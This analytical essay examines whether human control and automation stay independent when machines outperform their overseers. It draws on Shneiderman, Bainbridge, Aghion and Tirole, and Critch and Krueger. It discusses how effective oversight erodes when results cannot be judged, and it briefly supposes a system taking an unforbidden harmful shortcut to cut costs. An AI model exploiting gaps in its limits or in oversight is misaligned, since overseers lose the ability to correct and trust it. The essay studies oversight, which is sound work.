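# Are human control and automation still independent when machines outperform people?

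## The claim that control and automation are separate dimensions

Automation is the share of a task's sensing, analysis, decision and execution that a machine carries out. Human control, in the broad sense, is people's ability to make a system's behaviour or its results depend on what they want. Engineers have long treated the two as opposite ends of one scale, so that more automation meant less human control. In 2020 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued instead that they are separate dimensions and that a well-designed system can have a great deal of both. He calls this approach human-centered AI.

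Shneiderman's examples are mostly devices such as cameras and elevators, whose users can see whether they got what they wanted. A harder case is a system that does a task better than anyone available to supervise it, using methods its supervisors cannot follow. Whether his claim covers such a system depends on exactly what he claimed and how much his argument relies on the examples.

### One scale, ten levels

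Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "supervisory control" for overseeing automation as it carries out a task. Thomas Sheridan of MIT (Sheridan, in *Automation*) divides the supervisor's role into six functions: planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The supervisor of a remote submersible, for instance, may leave nearly all of the moving and sensing to the machine. The supervisor still chooses the stretch of seabed to search, enters the search pattern, watches the sensor data, works out why the arm has stalled, takes over the arm if it stays stalled and plans the next dive differently.

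The single scale began with submersibles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles, and the arms and sensors on them, from a distance. No robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical question was how much computer help to add to a machine that a person steered. Their answer included a list of ten levels. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the short form of it that researchers usually cite, and each step up takes something from the person:

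| Level | The computer's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing from a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion on approval | Approving |
| 6 | Acts unless vetoed within a limited time | A veto against the clock |
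| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowing afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The wording of the list guarantees that control falls as automation rises, because each level describes what the machine does largely by stating what the person no longer does. No experiment could find a system that moved up the list without reducing its operator's control. The list also covers only one decision at a time. It leaves out who chose the job, who set limits on it and who can call it off. A person might keep all of those powers over a submersible that makes every decision between launch and recovery by itself.

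*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it), and a designer can set the level of automation separately for each. An air traffic display might gather and sort radar returns automatically but leave every instruction to the controller. By contrast, the scale for cars that the engineering society SAE published in 2014 has a single dimension. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 2 the driver can have hands and feet off the controls at the same time, at level 4 the car performs all the safety-critical functions in certain areas and weather, and at level 5 it matches a human driver everywhere.

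Shneiderman thinks the four stages changed little because he reads their underlying message as still being that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair to the paper, whose stated purpose was to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent. It is also unfair to Sheridan, who calls it "silly" to regard automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive. By Shneiderman's own account, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. The scheme still has defenders, including Wickens, whose *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) argues that the trade-off model built on it remains useful for design once researchers simplify it in some places and elaborate it in others. The dispute is therefore over whether the trade-off is a fact about automated systems or a product of how engineers drew the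 chart, more than over whether people should stay in charge.

### A second axis

Shneiderman objects to the single line partly because of how it affects designers. He calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" because designers who believe that more automation always means less control will stop looking for designs that increase both.

Shneiderman also holds that pursuing autonomy for its own sake has a bad record. The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice. Researchers as far back as Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote of the "ironies of automation" in 1983, had warned that automation can make the human's job harder. Shneiderman summarises the common complaint that people spend more effort monitoring an autonomous machine because they are unsure what it will do, and often perform worse. In other cases, automation clearly adds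 to control. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are difficult to reach. His arguments rest on a belief that people and computers differ in kind. He will not call a computer a teammate or a collaborator, and wants designers to treat it as equipment that someone operates and is responsible for.

His alternative puts automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one. The top right quadrant, high on both, is often but not always the one he wants designers to aim for. He places most systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy" on the right-hand side, where automation is high. The bottom right, with high automation and low control, holds devices that must act fast. The top left holds activities that people want to do themselves, such as riding a bicycle, playing the piano or baking, where automation would defeat the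 purpose. The bottom left holds clocks, mousetraps and land mines.

Shneiderman places two danger zones along the outer edges. Excessive automation is at the far right, and his main example is MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, which took its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor. Because its designers believed that MCAS could not fail, the user manual did not describe it and pilots had no training in how to switch to manual override. Excessive human control is along the top, where people are free to make deadly mistakes. The remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action under set conditions. A jet's thrust reversers will not engage until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door shut above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Shneiderman counts interlocks as good design even though they take an option away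 from the person at the controls, so in his view more human control is not always better.

His book *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022) extends the framework with four design metaphors. "Supertools" amplify what a user can do, "tele-bots" act at a distance under a person's direction, "active appliances" do a well-defined household or commercial job, and control centers are rooms or screens from which people watch automated systems, step in, and later trace what went wrong through an audit trail. A reviewer for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (*Book Review*, 2022) takes the two axes to mean that designers should seek the most automation that still permits the highest level of human supervisory control. This reading is cautious, because it implies that automation could go past the point where such supervision is possible and that designers should stop there.

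### Four designs for one pump

Shneiderman's most detailed example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which a pump lets people with severe cancer or recovering from surgery give themselves pain medication. He outlines a version for each quadrant.

The simplest design is a morphine drip that delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. Nobody adjusts anything, so automation and control are both low. If the designer adds sensors and lets the machine vary the dose by time of day, activity and body signs, automation rises but the patient still has no control. The weakness of that design, Shneiderman points out, is that the sensors do not assess the pain the patient perceives. Another version instead raises control by letting the patient squeeze a trigger to determine the dosing, the frequency and the total. An interlock limits this control, typically by locking the trigger for six to ten minutes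 and capping the total over one to four hours.

The version he recommends keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose based on data about the patient and the disease. It prevents overdoses and gives patients an explanation of why limits matter. It also connects to a hospital control center, where staff monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review audit trails to improve the next generation of pumps.

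On the manual pump, the patient's squeeze sets the dose within the interlock's limits, but on the recommended pump it only requests a dose, and software sets the amount. The patient has therefore lost some control over the dose, while the staff in the control center have gained some control over the whole fleet of pumps. Shneiderman places both designs high on the control axis, which is defensible if the axis measures whether people get the pain relief they want, but much less so if it measures who picks the dose.

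The squeeze also signals how much pain the patient is in, which the pump can't otherwise detect, so human control improves the treatment here. If a sensor could measure pain more accurately than patients report it, the trigger would still give patients authority over their treatment, but it would be harder to say what it added to the result.

Cameras and elevators also combine human control with automation. A phone camera previews the picture, sets aperture and focus, and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user points, zooms and presses the button. If the automatic focus lands on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can move it by touching the screen. Elevator passengers choose a direction and a floor, and the elevator lights the buttons to acknowledge each request and shows its progress. Its software handles the doors and coordinates several cars, and firefighters have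 override controls.

In an interview for The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman said that designers can combine high automation "for some tasks" with high human control "for creative and personal preference tasks". This description is more exact than the two-axis chart. The camera scores high on both axes largely because it combines jobs that the machine does, such as exposure, with jobs that the person does, such as framing. Taken individually, many of those jobs could still be placed on the old single scale from human control to automation. Touch-to-focus is an exception, since the camera focuses automatically by default but the user can take over the same job at any time. But this works because anyone can see when the camera has focused on the bush and left the friend blurred.

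### What Shneiderman concedes

Shneiderman places some good systems, including airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, at high automation and low control rather than in the top right quadrant, because nobody has time to intervene. People shape these devices beforehand through careful design and extensive testing, and afterwards by monitoring them in use. He accepts that a device may be trustworthy even when its speed rules out human control at the moment of action.

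His plan for cars contains a similar concession. He rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated with inadequate human control, and sets a target of high levels of both by 2040. Yet he expects drivers to need less control as safety features improve, and regional centers to take over more of the supervision, managing thousands of cars much as air traffic control manages planes. Control over the journey would still rate high on his chart, but it would shift from the driver to an institution.

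A person may be unable to intervene usefully because they lack time or because they don't know what a better action would be. An overseer who has a week to review an output but can't tell a good one from a bad one is not much better placed than a driver who has no time to control an airbag. The framework has no region for the overseer's case.

Shneiderman also makes success conditional on designs being "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". Requiring them to be controllable comes close to making his claim true by definition, since a controllable system is one that people can control. His argument therefore rests on the other two conditions, which depend on the user as much as on the machine. His more detailed design rules also depend on both. He recommends interfaces that let people form and revise their intent, a continuous display of the objects they are working on, quick and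 reversible actions, feedback on each action, progress indicators and a report on completion. An elevator passenger needs only to see the right floor number light up, but a chemist who receives a completion report on a new molecule still has to find out whether the molecule works.

Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to different tasks, as a direction for future research. Until those measures exist, placing a device on the chart is a matter of judgment, and nobody can check across a large sample of systems whether control tends to fall as automation rises. He also says it is difficult to know what to do about the loss of skills that people will need when automation fails, and how people can stay vigilant when they have less to do. Lost skills or reduced vigilance could lower people's control of a system over the years, even if its buttons and overrides never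 change. In a later commentary, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman expected other researchers to challenge and refine his ideas, and left their validation to future studies.

The most important detail is how he assigns tasks to quadrants. Predictable, well-understood tasks, such as changing gear in an automatic car, can go in the bottom right, where the machine runs them with little human control. Complex, poorly understood tasks in varying settings belong in the top right. His reasoning is sensible for the machines he had in mind. Software fails when circumstances change, as Google Flu Trends did when its forecasts of outbreaks went wrong after a promising start, and people cope better with surprises. Once engineers have standardised the setting, as they did with elevator shafts, the computer can do more of the work.

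But a comprehension gap is also most likely on complex, poorly understood tasks, meaning that overseers cannot follow how or why a system reached its result, or cannot judge the result unaided. The framework therefore demands the most human control where systems are hardest to make comprehensible and predictable. For medical, financial and legal advice, Shneiderman responds that an alert decision maker may have time to reflect on the recommendation, consult colleagues or probe more deeply. Extra time helps when people could have reached the answer themselves with more effort. If the machine handles surprises better than they do, the original reason for keeping them in the top right quadrant, where human control and automation are both high, no longer holds, and human control there needs another justification.

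### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Shneiderman has tended to dismiss the premise of the superhuman case. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) urged readers to abandon the idea that a machine acting on its own could meaningfully surpass or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. When he uses the word "superhuman", as on the web page for his book *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2022), he means capabilities that people gain from their tools. This doesn't fully settle the question, because a chess program can play better than everyone who might supervise it without exceeding human intelligence in any broad sense.

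Shneiderman takes much the same view of AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on a user's behalf. In *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, dated 30 April, Shneiderman (2026) writes that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and that the word "agent" misleads people by making computers sound human. He proposes that chatbots show a panel of check boxes and menus for goal, style, tone and format beside the blank prompt window, so that users can recognise what they want instead of recalling how to ask for it. Chirag Shah, who studies how people seek information, replied that a hammer does not reshape what its users believe they know. Another researcher, Ryen White, asked how to keep people in control as AI takes on long and complex tasks. The panels help users say what they want but do little to help them judge a result that is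 beyond their own abilities.

Shneiderman resists the premise that machines will outperform people, but Nielsen (2026), another veteran of usability research, accepts it. In *UX Roundup*, he expects superintelligence around 2030 and thinks AI will soon have better judgment than people about which work is good. He still expects people to stay in control, because AI did not evolve, has no desires of its own and "will do what it is told". Human control would then consist only of deciding what AI should do. Nielsen asserts that AI has no desires more than he argues for it. Even if he is right, it means only that the machine would not resist. Someone with worse judgment than the machine would still need a way to find out whether it did what they meant.

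Wei Xu, one of the most active current writers on human-centered AI, applies the claim to AI. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, credits Shneiderman with breaking a "false trade-off" and relabels the horizontal axis "AI autonomy". Xu contrasts AI with older automation such as elevators and washing machines, which have fixed logic and predictable output. He describes the output of AI systems as probabilistic, uncertain and often hard to interpret. An earlier chapter, Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, calls their behaviour unpredictable without qualification. Xu's contrast implies that the elevator is weak evidence about AI, and it puts two of Shneiderman's three design conditions in doubt from the start. Xu still insists that humans keep leadership and final decision-making authority. One reason he gives is that AI alone will be unable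 to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future, but this reason doesn't apply where AI handles them better than its overseers do.

People can also keep the right to decide after losing the ability to use it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which treats high human control combined with high machine autonomy as the ideal, gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, making the traders' authority meaningless.

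The single scale is still in use. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares six agent harnesses (the software around a language model that lets it act) and ranks them on an axis of "autonomy versus control". Cline requires human approval for every sensitive action, giving up speed for safety, while Codex CLI offers graded permission modes as a compromise. People who build agents have to choose where to set this trade-off.

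The claim has grown stronger as later papers have repeated it. Shneiderman's 2020 paper describes "decoupling" control from automation and concludes that high levels of both are possible. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) stays close to that, calling the two compatible, and *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) presents the old trade-off between them as a false dichotomy. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), a framework for training schoolteachers, calls them "independent dimensions". The example of a camera proves that a device can have both, but it doesn't show that adding automation leaves control unchanged, which is what many readers will take "independent" to mean.

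## What "control", "independent" and "superhuman" mean here

Whether a patient using the pain pump Shneiderman recommends has much control depends on how we define "control". Without a definition that settles such cases, nobody can say whether more automation reduces control.

### Making results depend on what people want

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. According to the 2015 edition, quoted in Gentry's *Extended Control Systems* (2020), A controls B if and only if A can bring about whichever state it wants for B, within B's "normal range of states". Control therefore depends on what would happen if A wanted something different. A passenger who wants to go to Leeds, on a train that is going there anyway, does not control the train. The limit to a "normal range" means that a driver can control a car even though it can't fly. Control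 also comes in degrees. If B could be in a state that A wants, but A can't put it there, then A lacks control of B to that extent.

Gentry adds a condition from another philosopher, Josh Shepherd, to rule out luck. The person must be able to succeed across a wide range of similar circumstances, and in the usual way. Someone who bets on red and wins gets what they wanted but doesn't control the roulette wheel.

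The word "can" is harder to define. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) that Dennett never made it concrete. McCarthy preferred a definition he had published with Patrick Hayes in 1969, for a set of simple machines that send one another signals. Under this definition, machine 1 can put machine 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from machine 1 would have that effect, even if machine 1 will never send it. The definition is exact, but it also implies that a burglar can open any combination safe, because some sequence of digits would open it, even if the burglar has no way to find that sequence. Overseers of a system that outperforms them may have the same problem if their controls work but they don't know which inputs would produce the result they want. To have control in a useful sense, they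 must be able to find the right input as well as send it.

The A in Dennett's definition need not be a person. Gentry applies the definition to a camera, where the photographer controls the autofocus by switching it on and the autofocus controls the lens. The photographer controls the lens only as far as he can still choose among its positions. If he just switches on the autofocus, he gets whatever focus the camera sets, but he can regain most of the range by tapping the screen to move the focus.

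Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They think people value control mainly as a means to an end. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. They exclude anything that would happen regardless, such as the sunrise, and they insist on asking who is in control and at what level.

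That definition suits their subject, which is how people and institutions might lose control of what they care about. But it is awkward for testing Shneiderman's claim, because a machine that became better at achieving people's goals would almost automatically increase their control, however little they decided for themselves. The old ten-level scale had the opposite problem, since its wording made control fall whenever automation rose. The broad sense of human control used so far is closer to Dennett's idea, and it treats whether control rises or falls with automation as an empirical question.

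### Four forms of control

People can control a machine in four ways. They can operate it by choosing its moves as it works, as a driver does with a steering wheel. They can approve its output or override it with their own choice. They can set its goals and limits in advance, in what engineers call a specification. They can also stop it or withdraw it from use.

A dishwasher gives its user some of these kinds of control but not others. As Shneiderman describes it, the user picks a setting, leaves the washing to sensors and timers, and can stop the machine to add another plate. The user therefore sets the goal and can halt the work. Few people feel that they have lost control, even though they do not direct the spray arms or approve each rinse.

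The four forms of control require different knowledge. An operator needs to know a good move at every moment. Someone overriding a machine needs to know a better alternative, while someone approving its output only needs to judge that it is good enough. People who set goals need to know what they want and how to state it so that the machine does it. Stopping requires the least knowledge, because a person only has to know that continuing would be worse than stopping, although an aircraft in flight is much harder to stop than a dishwasher.

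Different people can also hold different forms of control over the same system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the oversight of an AI tool that checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist can correct the report on one patient. A developer monitors the tool's results across many patients and retrains it if the results get worse, and a hospital's compliance officer can order retraining. The radiologist might lose the ability to improve on individual reports while the hospital's control over the tool as a whole stayed the same or grew.

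### The right to decide and the ability to use it

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can keep the right to decide but lose most of its value. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss holds formal authority and a subordinate suggests projects.

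At the start, neither of them knows which of several projects are good. Some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Both then put effort into finding out. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*, and a higher probability costs more effort. If the subordinate has found out, he recommends the project he likes best. If the boss has found out, she ignores the recommendation unless it matches her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal. On average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is therefore

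*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her effort.

When she is uninformed, it is rational for her to approve the subordinate's proposal without scrutiny. She could reject it, but because α is above zero she expects it to do her some good, and anything she picked herself might be a disaster. The subordinate therefore has real authority, even though he has neither deceived nor overpowered her.

In the model, the boss puts less effort into learning about the projects as the subordinate gets better at his job. She gets *B* if she is informed and *e*α*B* on average if she isn't, so becoming informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Suppose *B* is 100 and α is 0.8. If the subordinate finds the answer half the time, becoming informed is worth 60 to her. If he finds it 99% of the time, it is worth about 21, so she learns less and approves more proposals that she hasn't assessed. She has the same formal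 authority as before but determines fewer of the results. She is still better off, because her average payoff when uninformed has risen from 40 to about 79.

If the subordinate is a machine, this gives a reason to doubt that automation leaves control unaffected, even when the overseer is neither lazy nor too trusting. A few features of the model don't carry over. The human subordinate works less hard when he expects his boss to overrule him, and a machine may not react that way. More importantly, Aghion and Tirole assume the boss can learn as much as she is willing to work for. An overseer with a comprehension gap may be unable to learn enough with any realistic amount of effort. *E* is then close to zero, and her payoff depends almost entirely on the machine's competence, *e*, and on how well its aims match hers, α.

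The paper treats α as fixed, but a footnote suggests that a boss could raise it through recruitment, training and rules that restrict what subordinates may do. For a machine, the equivalents are design, training and limits set in advance. An overseer who can no longer improve on individual decisions could still have a lot of influence by raising α, provided she can tell whether she has raised it.

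Even an ignorant boss has some control over individual proposals. If one of the possible projects would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate proves that he isn't proposing that one. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify for herself, and not with soft information, which is just the subordinate's word. They also consider a case where the subordinate starts work without asking and the boss can halt it later at a cost. She does so only if she discovers that letting him continue would lose her more than stopping him. She can keep both powers long after she can no longer usefully judge which project is best, but both depend on evidence reaching her in a form she can use.

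### Control without comprehension

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separate three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining control of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Their examples of control are shutting the system down, repairing it and dismantling it, so they use the word more narrowly than this section does, mostly for stopping a system, and treat setting goals as instruction.

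Critch and Krueger consider the objection that pulling the plug is itself an instruction, which the laws of physics carry out. They reply that it is a special kind of instruction because it overrides those from every other channel. It also requires no understanding of the machine. Someone with no idea how a freezer works can still unplug it, so control without comprehension is at least conceivable.

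People's ability to switch a machine off may not last. Critch and Krueger note that some machines, such as the internet, have no owner and no easy off switch. They also coin the word "prepotent" for AI whose effects on the world nobody could stop or reverse once people deployed it.

Gaube and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They hold that intervening requires both the causal influence to act and the understanding to recognise when action is needed. But the understanding they require can be fairly modest. The freezer's owner knows to do something when there is water on the kitchen floor, without knowing anything about compressors. People who can't follow how a system works but can judge its results still have grounds for approving its output, revising its goals or switching it off. If they can't judge the results either, they can still switch it off, but they have no good reason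 to do so at one time rather than another. An organisation that holds such people accountable risks what Gaube and colleagues call "the illusion of human control", in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

### Three readings of "independent"

The claim that control and automation are independent could mean any of three things:

- **Distinctness:** control and automation are different quantities, so measuring one does not measure the other.
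- **Compatibility:** a single system can have a lot of both.
- **Non-interference:** raising automation does not itself lower control or make it costlier to keep.

A car's speed and its safety are distinct, and they are compatible, since a modern car can be both faster and safer than one from 1950. But speed still interferes with safety, because driving any particular car faster makes it less safe, and making a fast car safe costs money.

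The camera and elevator examples show that control and automation are distinct and compatible in those devices. Non-interference is a claim about what happens when automation increases, so testing it requires at least two versions of a system that differ only in how automated they are. It also requires a way to check whether people can get the results they want from the more automated version with as little effort as from the other.

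The elevator comes close to providing such a comparison, because automation replaced a human operator and passengers can still choose their floor. But it is a favourable case, because the goal is a floor number and everyone can see whether the elevator has reached it. Defending non-interference in general would require the same comparison for many tasks, including some where people struggle to tell a good result from a bad one.

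The clause about cost also matters. A hospital that automates its pain pumps might keep all its control over them by paying staff to watch the pumps and review the records. That control now depends on a budget, and will fall if the hospital cuts that budget. An advocate of non-interference could blame the cut rather than the automation. That is logically fair, but the reason for automating is often to save labour.

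Automation could also interfere with one form of control and leave another intact. When a machine takes over part of a task, people stop operating that part, although they may be able to take it back, as a driver can with cruise control. They might also still set the goal and be able to stop the work. So whether automation reduces human control depends on which form of control is meant and who holds it.

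### Four ways to outperform an overseer

Superhuman task performance means doing a given task better than the best people available to oversee the system. A chess program that beats everyone at a club is therefore superhuman for that club's purposes, even if a grandmaster could beat it. Better performance does not always create a comprehension gap. A pocket calculator outperforms its owner at long division, but the owner can check the answer by multiplying.

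Sometimes the machine's advantage is speed. High-frequency trading algorithms have triggered flash crashes, which Shneiderman says caused losses of billions of dollars in a few minutes. Nobody can approve orders one at a time at that pace. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that shift real authority to a subordinate, because the boss has no time to investigate. Speed mainly threatens people's ability to operate, approve and override. An exchange can still decide in advance when trading should halt, and Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage afterwards.

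When a machine is superhuman in accuracy, the overseer has time to intervene but is wrong more often than the machine. Suppose the brain-scan tool misses fewer bleeds and raises fewer false alarms than the radiologist who reviews its reports. Even if she spends all afternoon on a scan, she can still make the report worse by changing it, unless she has information about the patient that the tool lacks. Her power to override the tool is therefore much less useful, but the hospital can still judge the tool as well as before, because later scans and operations show whether its reports were correct.

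A machine may also find options that its overseers never considered. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a player in unfamiliar environments and counts the actions needed to solve them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. It must have found shorter routes than the baseline players took, and anyone watching can confirm that it finished the level. This ability mainly makes it harder to set limits, because people write limits with the options they can think of in mind. An unforeseen shortcut is harmless in a game, but if a company tells a system to cut its costs, the cheapest method might be a harmful one that the company did not think to forbid.

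The hardest case is a result that nobody can judge. A system might recommend lifelong treatment based on a pattern in medical data that no physician can follow, with benefits that would take forty years to appear. The patient can refuse and the doctor can propose something else, but neither has much basis for doing so, or for agreeing. A long mathematical proof found by a machine is less troubling when a proof checker can verify each step, even if no mathematician could have produced the proof.

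The table sets out how each kind of superiority affects each form of control, assuming that the machine is better in that respect only.

| Form of control | Faster | More accurate | Finds unconsidered options | Results nobody can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Impossible at the machine's pace | Possible, with worse results | Possible, but misses the better options | Possible, but with no feedback to learn from |
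| Approving or overriding | Impossible unless the machine waits | Approval adds little; overriding often does harm | Still useful if the outcome is visible | A formality |
| Setting goals and limits | Largely intact | Largely intact | Goals intact; limits have gaps | Possible, but nobody can tell whether the system complied |
| Stopping or withdrawing | May come too late | Intact, but gives up the better results | Intact if people notice the harm in time | Possible, but with no sign of when to do it |

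Speed is the only one of the four that physically prevents people from acting. With the others, people can still use the controls but gain less by doing so. Formal authority can therefore appear intact in an organisation chart, or on a control panel, after effective control has gone. The last column is the most serious because it damages all four forms at once.

Real systems will often combine these advantages, and some combinations are harder to control than any one advantage alone. A fast system whose results people can judge might run under fixed limits, with an audit at the end of each day. If the system also finds options that nobody foresaw, the limits will have gaps, and auditors may discover a gap only after the system has used it several thousand times.

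### Superhuman at what?

All of this applies task by task, because the performance of current AI is very uneven. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch expects of human work. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Mantell and Stewart also report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

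Newer models did not close the gap. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that top its index of general capability. One of the six, Fable 5.2, had set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These results show that a high general score is a poor guide to whether a model outperforms the people overseeing it on a particular job, though one organisation's tasks are a small sample and its standard for good work may not be typical.

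A single model is also uneven in its strengths. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematician and a programmer supervising the same model may therefore need different arrangements. One person may also need different arrangements for two stages of the same project, and might do well to leave the model's calculations alone but overrule its choice of which findings to report.

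Hong and colleagues give several reasons why systems do better on benchmarks than in real work, one of which is that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade. This is a problem for the last column of the table, because if nobody can judge a system's results on a task, nobody can directly establish that it is superhuman there. People would have to infer it from the system's record on tasks they can grade, which is risky given the uneven results above. An overseer who defers to the system on such a task may be giving up control to something that is no better at it than she is.

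## Approving and overriding a system that is usually right

An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is better than she is. Organisations often try to keep people in charge by having a machine propose a decision, which a person approves or replaces. This gives the person the final say, but it improves the results only if she can tell when the machine is wrong.

### Bainbridge's argument

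Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why that may be too much to ask. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, in which a computer ran the process while an operator watched. If engineers can fully specify a decision, she pointed out, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more accurately. Nobody can then check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and this leads to trouble:

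1. The computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough to make them.
2. The operator has to say which of the computer's decisions are acceptable.
3. Saying which are acceptable takes the same judgement that was not good enough.
4. The operator therefore has "an impossible task".

Bainbridge leaves step 3 unstated, but her conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Step 1 is true of some automation but false of much of the rest. Elevator operators were good at finding the right floor, and building owners replaced them for other reasons. Where human judgement does fall short, it may only be too slow, so the operator can still find mistakes in the log afterwards. Or it may be less accurate on average, but the person will still sometimes be right when the machine is wrong.

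A designer could give the operator a less demanding job than the one in step 2, such as confirming that a pressure reading stays within a range shown on the screen. But Bainbridge pointed out that a computer that can work out the correct range can also compare the reading with it and sound an alarm. The operator then adds nothing until the computer fails, and Bainbridge asked how anyone would notice that failure.

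Step 3 is the weakest, because recognising a good answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who has failed to solve an anagram for an hour can confirm the solution in a second when shown it. The step does hold where nobody can judge the result unaided. Her conclusion is therefore sound for a narrower case than she stated, in which overseers cannot check the result and can rely only on the kind of judgement that the machine has already surpassed. Shneiderman's claim is also most in doubt in that case.

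Bainbridge also argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, and work at a pace the person can keep up with. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement began. Meeting these requirements may not be the most efficient way to do the job.

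A factory computer could schedule production using a few priority rules that every shift supervisor knows, or it could search millions of possible schedules for the cheapest. A supervisor can dispute each step of the first method, but can only accept or reject the result of the second. The factory can therefore combine detailed human control with fully automatic scheduling, but only by using the simpler rules, which produce worse schedules. This loss in quality grows as the gap widens between the best available method and the best method that people can follow.

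Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Why people stop checking

More recent writers apply Bainbridge's argument to machine learning and divide it into four problems: capacity, attention, attitude and currency (keeping skills up to date). The monitor's impossible task is a capacity problem, since the machine handles more information than the monitor can, or handles it faster, as in high-frequency trading.

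The attention problem arises even when the person monitoring is a better judge than the machine. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

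People who work with a reliable machine also come to assume that it is infallible, and may trust it over their own senses. This happens to experts as well as novices, and training does little to prevent it. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes caseworkers on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who were tempted to change their own risk estimates to match a computer model's. People can also trust a machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also quotes a finding that people left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

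Skills fade when people rarely use them, so a person who monitors a machine may no longer be able to do its job when they have to take over.

Better alarms can help with attention, and regular practice can help with skills, but neither makes the monitor a better judge than the machine. The capacity problem also makes the attitude problem harder to fix, because someone who usually can't tell the machine's good decisions from its bad ones has little reason to study each one. Some apparent complacency may therefore be reasonable, like the uninformed boss's unquestioning approval in Aghion and Tirole's model.

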